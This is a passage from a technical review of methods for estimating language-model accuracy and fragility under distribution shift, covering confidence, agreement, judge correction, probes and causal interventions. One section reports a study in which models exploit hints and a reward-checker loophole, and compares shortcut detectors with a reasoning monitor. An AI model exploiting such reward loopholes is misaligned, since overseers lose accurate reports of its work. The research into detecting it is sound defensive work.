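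That result sounds far better than any result from sharpness, but the task was easier. The nine models differ in size and in how much specialised training they received, so a developer could have guessed much of the order from their names. Li and colleagues recommend the gap only as a coarse filter within one model family, to weed out versions that have clearly not adapted to a subject. A harder test would compare models of the same size and with the same amount of mathematical training, and would check the ranking on reworded problems.

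### Designing the study for language models

None of the studies described here carried out the broad evaluation that Štefánik proposed in 2022. Andriushchenko and colleagues come closest, but they used only one language model, an older one, fine-tuned on one language task. Deng and colleagues tested a training method, and Li and colleagues tested a single new measure.

A university group could run a first version with four open-weight models and four tasks, such as inference, paraphrase detection, question answering and translation. Testing three values each for learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout gives 81 configurations. With three random seeds per configuration, the 16 model-task pairs would require 3,888 fine-tuning runs. All runs for a given model and task should stop at the same training loss, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

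For every run, the experimenters would compute adaptive and Rényi sharpness, the variance of the gradients, norms of the change from the pretrained weights, and the dispersion gap. They would then measure accuracy on held-out data from the original source and on several labelled shifted sets, including HANS and PAWS for the classifiers. They would use the labels from the shifted sets only to check the measures. They would also report results separately for each shifted set, because a measure might predict performance on a new genre but fail to detect reliance on word overlap.

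The comparison should include two simple baselines, in-distribution accuracy and the learning rate. The main statistic would be the partial correlation between a measure and shifted accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy. The second would be the sign-error for pairs of runs that differ in one setting, with separate figures for the average, the worst tenth and the worst case. Štefánik planned to follow the methods of Dziugaite and colleagues and to limit his conclusions to the settings he had varied. Holding out one model and one task until the end would show whether the best measure works outside those settings.

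If no measure predicted generalisation better than in-distribution accuracy does, developers could stop computing them for this purpose. If one did, the result would apply only to models whose weights are available, and it might not extend to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Sharpness is computed from the loss on a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates new answers as its weights change. Experimenters would have to choose a fixed set of problems and checked solutions, and the measured sharpness could depend on whose solutions they chose.

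## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Developers often have thousands of inputs from a new setting, such as customer messages from a new market, before anyone has labelled them. Measures based only on a model's weights give it the same score in every setting. With unlabelled inputs, a developer can run the model in the new setting and record its answers, its confidence and how often it agrees with other models. Researchers have used each of these signals to estimate accuracy. The best estimates are within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on some shifts, but most methods that use no new labels can give inaccurate estimates when a shortcut the model relies on stops working.

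### Confidence

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. In a calibrated model, 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right, so average confidence equals accuracy. Developers can calibrate a model on labelled data from the original source, but it may not stay calibrated on data from other sources.

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on the old data, and 88% average confidence on the new data. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compare several ways of using such numbers, including these three:

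- Average confidence takes the new confidence at face value and estimates 88%.
- Difference of confidence subtracts the fall in confidence from the old accuracy: 90 − (95 − 88) = 83%.
- Average thresholded confidence uses a cut-off. The developer finds the threshold that 90% of the old answers exceed, to match the old accuracy. If 76% of the new answers exceed the same threshold, the estimate is 76%.

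Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced the threshold method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) and found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across several image and language datasets. The method can correct for a model that is overconfident everywhere, because the threshold depends on the ranking of confidences rather than their values. However, it works only if the same threshold still separates the right number of answers after the shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the new data has its own correct threshold, which nobody can find without labels.

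All three methods can fail when a model relies on the word-overlap shortcut. Suppose the overlap-only model's confidence depends only on how many words two sentences share, and averages 90%, the same as its accuracy on pairs like its training data. If the new pairs have the same mix of high and low overlap, but overlap gives the right answer only half the time, the confidences stay the same. All three methods therefore still estimate 90% accuracy when the true accuracy is 50%.

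Reasoning models also lose calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tests it on another. The models' token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The paper's method, which learns from agreement between answers instead of labels, reduced the error to 0.08. But a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw token probabilities when moved from one mathematics dataset to another.

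#### The spread of predicted labels

A model can be confident on every input because it gives them all the same label. Deng, Tu and colleagues therefore combine confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions cover the possible labels. One of their measures uses entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all labels are equally likely:

*score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions*

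If a sentiment classifier labels every review positive with 95% confidence, its average prediction equals each individual prediction, so the score is 0. If it is just as confident but labels half the reviews negative, its average prediction is 50–50 and the score is about 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49.

In tests on image classifiers, Deng, Tu and colleagues found that measures combining both properties generally tracked accuracy best. These measures can fail when the labels are very uneven, since a classifier should call nearly everything positive if nearly all customers are satisfied. They also wouldn't help with the overlap-only model, because its mix of answers doesn't change.

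### Agreement between models

Two models can agree on a wrong answer, but if their mistakes differ, they will usually agree less often as they become less accurate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a regular form of this relationship. Where accuracy-on-the-line holds, agreement between pairs of neural networks on old and new data follows almost the same straight line as accuracy. A developer can measure agreement without labels, so the agreement line can stand in for the accuracy line:

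1. Take at least three models trained for the same task and measure their accuracy on labelled old data.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two models give the same answer on the old inputs, and then on the new ones.
3. Convert every percentage to the probit scale. The probit of a share *p*, written *Φ⁻¹(p)*, is the point on a standard normal distribution below which that share lies. Thus 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.
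4. Fit a line through the pairs: *Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b*.
5. If the pairs lie close to the line, apply the same *a* and *b* to each model's old accuracy and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose three pairs of models agree on 80%, 85% and 95% of the old inputs, and on 72%, 77% and 89% of the new ones. The fitted line has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.1. For a model with 90% accuracy on the old data:

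*Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28*

*0.8 × 1.28 − 0.1 ≈ 0.92*

*Φ(0.92) ≈ 0.82*

The estimated accuracy on the new data is about 82%.

#### Where the two lines match

Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks, mostly of images. *R²* in the table measures how closely the points follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | Accuracy *R²* | Agreement *R²* |
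|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| New version of ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| New version of CIFAR-10 (10.2) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Where the pattern held, the estimates had an average error of 2% or less. On the wildlife and cancer images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. A developer could see the scatter in agreement without labels and would know not to trust the estimate. Even on these images, Baek and colleagues report smaller errors than those of competing methods.

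The agreement and accuracy lines can differ even when both fit closely. On CIFAR-10.2, both have an *R²* above 0.99, but for a model with 90% accuracy on the original images, the agreement line gives about 80% and the accuracy line about 76%. The match also seems specific to neural networks. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, agreement can follow a line with a different slope from the accuracy line.

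Shared shortcuts are a more serious problem. If every model in the group relies on word overlap, they will all give the same wrong answers to the new pairs. Agreement will stay high, the fitted line will lie near the diagonal, and the method will predict almost no drop in accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can even rise when models are consistently wrong, and proposes comparing a model's predictions with those of an outside foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data. This helps if the outside model makes different mistakes, which is hard to check when both models may have learned from the same web pages.

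#### Making fine-tuned models differ

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to make similar mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making such models differ: varying the random starting weights of the head (a new output layer added for the task), the order of the training examples, or the 10% of the examples used for training. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, 450 times in total.

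The table gives the average error of the resulting estimates, as a percentage of the true score. The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD and tested on questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. The inference models were trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI.

| What varied between models | SQuAD to Amazon | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
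| Order of training examples | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of training examples | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only random heads reliably made the two lines match. With the other methods, the models agreed too often on the new data, which makes the accuracy estimates too high. Even the best result for inference is rough, since an error of 11.7% would be about 9 percentage points if the true accuracy were 80%.

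Fine-tuning several base models with different pretraining can also produce different mistakes. This also worked for the language tasks, so a developer may be able to use models that others have already fine-tuned and published. Mixing model families is riskier for images. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models trained only on images and models trained on images with text follow two separate accuracy lines, so a single line fitted to both groups would misrepresent each.

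These experiments mostly concern models fine-tuned with a new output layer. Outsiders can't vary such a layer in a commercial chatbot, and they may not know which data counts as "old". A useful extension would be to compare several chatbots on a labelled benchmark and a shifted version of it, then test whether agreement among them predicts the loss of accuracy, including on questions designed to trigger a common shortcut.

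Agreement between models can be useful for ranking performance even when its accuracy estimates are wrong. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that estimate accuracy without labels, agreement between image models ranked performance almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.979) on RxRx1, a shifted test set on which the models were badly calibrated. A ranking may be enough for a developer who only has to choose where to investigate first.

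### Error predictors

An error predictor is a second model trained or prompted to predict whether the first model's answer is wrong. It learns from examples where the right answers are known, then checks answers in the new setting. If it flags 230 of 1,000 new answers as errors, the estimated accuracy is 77%. Using a separate model seems reasonable, since Xiao and colleagues found that language models are typically no better at predicting their own mistakes than another model is.

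Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested whether such estimates put domains in the right order. They used two datasets:

- GeoOLID contains more than 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, which a model has to classify as offensive or not.
- Their selection from Amazon Reviews covers 15 product categories, each with 1,000 positive, 1,000 neutral and 1,000 negative reviews.

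The second model had to predict the errors of four base models: a simple linear classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Their average accuracy ranged from 78% to 88% on the tweets and from 57% to 75% on the reviews. The researchers took each city or category in turn as the source of training examples, estimated accuracy in the others, and compared the estimated ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

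| Error predictor | Rank correlation, tweets | Rank correlation, reviews | Accuracy at spotting errors, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 | not given |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.31 | −0.14 | 64% |
| Linear classifier | 0.13 | 0.35 | 83% |

Rammouz and colleagues conclude that a ranking is reliable only when the domains differ substantially in true accuracy and the predicted errors match the real ones.

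True accuracy varied more between cities (a standard deviation of 2.8 points) than between product categories (1.5 points). The categories are so close together that even their "true" ranking is partly due to chance. An accuracy of 70% measured on 3,000 reviews has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could account for nearly a third of the variance between categories. No error predictor could recover that part of the ranking.

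To rank the cities well, an error predictor needs its number of predicted errors to rise and fall with the number of real errors, which does not require high accuracy. A predictor that flags too many answers in every city can still meet this requirement. The base models are right on about 81% of the tweets on average, so a predictor that always answered "correct" would be about 81% accurate but provide no ranking. The linear predictor is only slightly more accurate than this and ranks the cities poorly. Gemma is less accurate but ranks them best.

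Rammouz and colleagues also tested the conditions by adding artificial errors. Widening the differences in accuracy raised the rank correlation from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Rankings were more stable when the errors were added to examples the predictor had already flagged, but this result is partly circular, because adding errors there makes the predictions correct.

A developer cannot verify either condition without labels from several new domains. It is also unclear in advance which error predictor to use, since Gemma ranks cities best but is useless for product categories. Llama-3.1-8B is the only language model in the table with a clearly positive correlation on both datasets, so it would be the natural one to test on a third.

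### Forecasting success on a new task

Sometimes a developer has no labelled data, even from an old setting. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied this case with 31 tabular datasets on subjects such as health, finance and transport. They turned each row into text and asked models for a risk score, such as the probability that a person has diabetes. They also had the models predict other columns, which gave 316 tasks in total.

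The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The standard deviation of the risk scores was the best of the signals they compared. A model that gives nearly everyone the same score is probably not separating the cases well.

Across the 31 original tasks, this spread explained 61% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. With so few tasks, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 34% to 79% and 4% to 54%). On the larger set of 316 tasks, GPT-4o-mini averaged an AUC of 0.72 overall and 0.84 on tasks where the standard deviation was at least 0.4.

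Two signals that seem more obvious were worse predictors of performance. Asking a model to rate its own ability from a description of the task gave some information for GPT-4o but almost none for the smaller models. A model's performance on other columns of the same dataset was also a poor guide. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, so a model that predicts one survey answer well may predict another from the same survey poorly.

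Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread of scores to screen out unpromising tasks, not to replace labelled tests. A high AUC doesn't mean the probabilities are right. In many tasks, the models ranked people well but overestimated or underestimated everyone's risk. A wide spread can also occur when a model relies on a shortcut and separates the cases confidently but wrongly.

Forecasts made without the test inputs are much less accurate. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from descriptions of the tests. GPT-5's forecasts were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would be harder.

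### Correcting automatic judgements with human labels

A developer who can afford a few hundred labels has a much safer option. Prediction-powered inference uses an automatic judge, usually a language model that marks answers as right or wrong, on a large set of cases. People then mark a small random sample of similar cases, and the difference between their marks and the judge's gives a correction:

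*estimated accuracy = judge's score on all cases − judge's average overstatement on labelled cases*

Suppose the judge accepts 84% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 other answers, it accepts 168 and people accept 156, so it overstates accuracy by 12 / 200, or 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 84 − 6 = 78%.

On average over many samples, this gives the right answer however biased the judge is, provided the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. The precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. With *p* for the judge's score, *n* for the number of unlabelled cases, *m* for the number of labelled ones, *d* for the share of disagreements and *b* for the overstatement, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives:

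*standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n + (d − b²) / m)*

If the judge wrongly accepts 20 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejects 8, *d* is 14% and the standard error is about 2.6 points. The 95% interval runs from 73% to 83%. The 200 human labels alone would give 72% to 84%, so the judge adds very little precision. A better judge, with 13 wrong acceptances and one wrong rejection, would have the same 6-point bias but a standard error below 1.9 points. Without a judge, a developer would need about 500 human labels to get that precision.

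In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) applied the method to product search and found a similarly modest gain. They estimated how many of the top four results for a query were relevant. With 30 labelled queries, the standard error was 4.5 points using human labels alone and 3.7 points after adding 3,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. Labelling about 14 more queries would have reduced the error by the same amount. Using 60,000 judged queries brought no further improvement. In a live search system, they used 100 labelled queries and 8,400 unlabelled ones to choose between versions, and a later test with customers confirmed the choice.

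#### Labels from the new setting

The correction is valid only for the setting where people labelled the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Such a judge underrates accurate models and overrates inaccurate ones. The table applies the judge's error rates to a model that is right 90% of the time in the old setting and 60% in the new one.

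| | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's score | 84% | 66% |
| Overstatement | −6 points | +6 points |

A developer using labels from the old setting would add 6 points to the new score, giving 72%, when the true figure is 60%. The correction doubles the error, even though the judge has not changed.

Lee and colleagues recommend an older formula that uses the judge's two error rates separately:

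*accuracy = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected)*

For the new setting, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60, which is correct. However, the formula requires both error rates to stay the same. If the new topic is harder to judge and the judge accepts 50% of wrong answers there, its score is 74%, and the formula with the old error rates gives 73% instead of 60%. Only labels from the new setting would reveal this error.

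### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, because different assumptions about the shift can fit the same observations and imply different accuracies. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if we assume enough about the shift to determine the right answers to the new inputs.

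The earlier spam filter, for example, catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary mail. When half of incoming messages are spam, it flags 47.5% of all messages and is 92.5% accurate. Suppose it now flags only 22%, and a developer knows nothing else about the new messages.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Accuracy on the new messages |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The filter's error rates on spam and on ordinary mail | 94.0% |
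| Covariate shift | The share of spam among flagged and among unflagged messages | 91.4% |

Accuracy has risen under one assumption and fallen under the other, and we could not tell which assumption is right by collecting more unlabelled messages. If the definition of spam has also changed, accuracy could have almost any value.

With language data, a model may also be unable to learn some relevant facts from the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing methods overlook shifts in these omitted variables, and that evaluations can be wrong as a result. The earlier review that said "it doesn't run" is a simple example if nothing identifies the product. If a shop starts selling more mascara and less software, more of the reviews with those words will be compliments.

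Labelling a small random sample from the new setting avoids these assumptions, as long as the labellers can determine the right answers. If accuracy is near 80%, 100 labels give a margin of error of about 8 points, 400 give 4 points, and 1,000 give 2.5 points.

Far fewer labels are enough to catch a large failure. Suppose an estimator gives 90% for the overlap-only model on data where its true accuracy is 50%. A developer labels 30 random cases and rejects the estimate if the model got fewer than 24 right. This rule would catch the failure more than 99.9% of the time and wrongly reject a true accuracy of 90% less than 3% of the time. The same 30 labels would reveal little about a group that makes up 5% of the inputs, since the sample would include only one or two of its members. The developer would need to label extra cases from that group and reduce their weight when calculating overall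 accuracy.

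## Predicting fragility from a model's internal activations

A developer can estimate a model's overall accuracy in a new setting by labelling a random sample from it, but this doesn't show which correct answers are fragile. A model that solves a competition problem might fail after a change of names, a typing error or an extra sentence. The developer could write such variants and run the model on them, but someone has to check each variant and its answer. Several research groups are instead trying to predict whether the model would fail on the variants from its internal activations while it solves the original problem. Their detectors do better than chance, but most get worse on unfamiliar data, and it is unclear whether they detect fragile reasoning or just hard problems.

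### How a probe works

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, converts a vector *h* into a probability:

*p(robust) = σ(w · h + b)*

The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights *w* and *b* but leaves the language model as it is. To build a probe for fragility, an experimenter would:

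1. Run the model on problems it can solve, and save its activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on variants of each problem, and label the original answer "robust" or "fragile".
3. Fit the probe on some of the problems.
4. Test it on the rest, keeping all examples from one problem on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the probe could do well by recognising the problem.

Most published probes predict whether an answer is right, which is simpler than predicting fragility. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets, trained such probes on four fifths of them and tested on the rest. Linear probes were hard to beat on data similar to their training data, and 128 to 256 labelled answers were often enough for good results.

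A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information to answer. If a model is bad at chemistry, for example, a probe could predict many of its errors by detecting that a question is about chemistry.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict fragility. Entrants judge individual answers, whereas Štefánik proposed in 2022 estimating how well a model generalises overall. The problems and models come mainly from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Each test case consists of a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of shift. An entry must output 0 if the model gets most of the shifted variants of the problem wrong, and 1 otherwise.

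Mathematicians generate variants by writing a symbolic solution chain for each problem, extending the templates of GSM-Symbolic to olympiad level. One published example is a geometry problem with blanks for the three side lengths of a triangle. A seven-step Python program calculates the answer from these lengths, starting with the angle bisector theorem and ending with a reduced fraction.

Even in this example, the program can return a wrong answer for inputs that meet the stated constraints. For the sides BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40, the exact answer is a fraction with a denominator of 448,709, but the program only tries denominators up to 999. A model that solved this variant correctly would be marked wrong, so the organisers would have to filter out such inputs.

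The planned shifts are rephrasing, renaming, moving the problem to another subject, adding a distracting sentence, introducing typos, and expert edits that exploit mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. Another expert edit makes the problem unsolvable, so failing on that version does not show that the original solution was fragile.

#### Size and labels

The organisers plan to use 180 problems, 150 for training and 30 for the hidden test, and say that half of each set will not have appeared online before. With at least eight models, they expect about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. If an entry is right on 69% of 240 independent cases, its margin of error is about 6 points. But the test cases come from only 30 problems, and if all eight models tended to be robust or fragile on the same ones, the margin could approach 17 points. The organisers plan to calculate confidence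 intervals by resampling test examples, but they should resample whole problems instead.

The labels are also coarser than a developer might want. A model that fails 40% of the variants still counts as robust. The organisers intend to leave out unclear cases, such as problems a model solves on only some attempts. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline answers a developer would most need help with.

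#### First results

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on a sample of the data, using an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten-fold cross-validation. A probe on the last input token reached 58.37% accuracy (± 7.5) at its best layer, and a classifier that tracks the model's confidence as it writes out its reasoning reached 69.23% (± 10.13), compared with 50% for guessing. If the ± values are standard deviations across folds, the standard errors are about 2.4 and 3.2 points, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because the folds share training data. Some of the probe's small lead over chance may also come from choosing the best layer.

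The organisers also list large drops in accuracy on particular problems. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one rephrased problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on one with typing errors. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such drops occur. All the scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per version. If so, a difference as large as ten right answers versus six would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Four of the nine listed drops come from one model on a single problem, which it solved only 60% of the time in its original form.

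The final leaderboard is scheduled for 1 December 2026, and a workshop for 11 or 12 December. A high score may not be a success for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because the rules also permit black-box statistics. Each entry gets an hour per problem on eight GPUs, so it seems a team could write its own rephrasings, run the model on them and count how often the answer changes, without using any activations. The organisers should include this method as a baseline.

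### Confidence that rises too early

A model that works through a problem should become surer of its answer as it goes along. If it takes the answer from a hint, it may be sure from the start and write the working as a justification. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this difference to detect shortcuts. They cut off the written reasoning after each step, force the model to start its answer, and record the probability *pᵢ* of each possible next token. Confidence is the negative entropy of these probabilities:

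*confidence = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

It is zero for complete certainty and falls as the model becomes less sure. The detector summarises the whole curve by the area under it. Here is an invented example, with the average standing in for the area:

| Share of reasoning completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer taken from a hint | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| Answer worked out | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −1.05 |

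Both answers end with the same confidence, so a detector that only looked at the end could not tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues created shortcuts in three ways:

- Explicit hint: the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the correct one.
- Implicit hint: reinforcement learning trains the model on prompts that give away the answer without saying so. In mathematics, the answer appears as the question's index number.
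- Reward bias: the automatic checker used in training has a loophole. In mathematics, it accepts any answer divisible by 5 as well as the right one.

In the first two settings, an answer counts as a shortcut if it is right with the hint and wrong once the hint is removed. In the third, the researchers remove the loophole from the checker instead, and count an answer as a shortcut if only the checker with the loophole accepts it.

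They tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUC scores for telling shortcut answers from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Setting | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Implicit hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Reward bias | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the detector's weaker results on code to the length of code answers. It examines only the first token of the answer, which is less informative about a long answer than about a short number.

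A monitor based on GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, had F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.66 on mathematics. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts flagged. On evenly split data, flagging every answer would score 0.67. The confidence method scored between 0.73 and 0.95. TRACE, which samples eight answers at each point, did slightly better on implicit hints in mathematics for all three models, but it took about 4 seconds per question, while the confidence method took less than half a second. Detection was hardest early in training, when a model had begun to use the shortcut but did not yet depend on it, which is when a developer would most like to catch the problem.

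Question difficulty probably doesn't explain these results. Shortcut answers are, by definition, answers to questions the model gets wrong without a hint, and a model would normally be less sure about such questions at the start. However, genuine answers can come from prompts without a hint. If many did, the detector might only be detecting whether the prompt contained one. A stricter comparison would put the hint in every prompt and compare questions the model can solve alone with those it can't.

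Early confidence is also normal on easy questions. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging questions for the mathematics tests, so the detector might raise more false alarms on ordinary ones. Removing a hint is also a special kind of shift, because when a typing error or a new name breaks a solution, the model may have had no hint to commit to. Running the detector on the AIMO cases would show whether early confidence predicts those failures too.

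### Intervening on activations

Probing reads a model's activations, whereas causal methods change them and measure the effect on the answer. A model given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should predict "Mary" as the next word. On one account, an internal variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name, and later layers copy that name.

To test this account, experimenters run the model on another sentence, "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is the second name. They take the part of its activations that seems to store "second" and insert it while the model processes the sentence about Mary and John. If the account is right, the output changes from "Mary" to "John".

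The inserted activation combines a base run with a source run:

*r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source*

The matrix *Q* selects the directions that store the variable. The values along those directions come from the source run, and everything else stays as it was in the base run. For example, if an activation has two numbers and only the first stores the variable, then (3, 7) in the base run and (−2, 4) in the source run give (−2, 7). A search procedure adjusts *Q* until such swaps change the output as the account predicts.

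*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* uses these swaps to predict whether a model's answer is right. One method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from a new input, inserts it into runs on several inputs that the model handled correctly, and measures how reliably the output changes to match the model's answer to the new input. If the output changes reliably across those runs, the answer probably came from the mechanism that worked on familiar examples. Another method, value probing, needs less compute but generally did worse. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the prediction.

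The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two kinds of shift. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives results for six of the ten shifts and, for output confidence, shows the best of four versions.

| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Output confidence | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
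| Who receives the object? Another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recall of facts: new worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams: added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction: longer input | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Following an instruction: rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC was 13.84% above that of earlier methods. However, on the price task with a new currency format, it scored 0.86 when the researchers extracted the model's actual answer from the output, but only 0.62 when they used the probability of the first few tokens.

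These results are encouraging for tasks whose solution researchers already understand. Nobody yet understands how a model solves an olympiad problem in comparable detail, so the method cannot yet be applied to the AIMO cases. Even on the multiple-choice exams, where questions from law to algebra share little besides their format, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than output confidence on familiar data (0.79 against 0.81). The experiment's task is also easier than the challenge's. In the experiment, the detector examines the model while it processes the shifted input and predicts whether that answer is right, whereas in the challenge it has to predict from a correct answer to the original whether later answers will be wrong.

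### The detector faces the same shift

The main objection to all these methods is that a detector is also trained on one set of data and then used on another. It can learn its own shortcuts and fail along with the model, or even when the model does not. On the price task, the last-token probe's AUC fell from 0.96 on familiar inputs to 0.63 after the currency format changed, although the model lost only 5 points of accuracy. When the sentences about who receives an object were rephrased, the same kind of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

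Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied this problem with more than 2,000 probes. They kept the number of training examples fixed while making the training data less and less like the test data. Their main measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. It starts from a curve that shows how the average quality of the remaining answers rises as one discards the least certain ones, and compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

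*ratio = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)*

A ratio of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The token-probability baseline uses only the probability of the model's answer and needs no training, so its score is the same in every column.

| Training data | Same dataset | Several other datasets, including the same task | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
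|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short answers: last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short answers: token probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long answers: middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long answers: last layer | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Long answers: token probability | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

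For short answers, the middle-layer probe beat the token-probability baseline on familiar data but did worse after every shift. Only one of the other trained methods for this model beat the baseline after any shift, scoring 0.59 on the mildest. Stacey and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that relies more on token probability the further an example lies from the training data. It scored 0.66 without a shift, 0.61 after the mildest shift, and 0.57 after the larger ones, the same as the baseline.

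#### Layers, tokens and features

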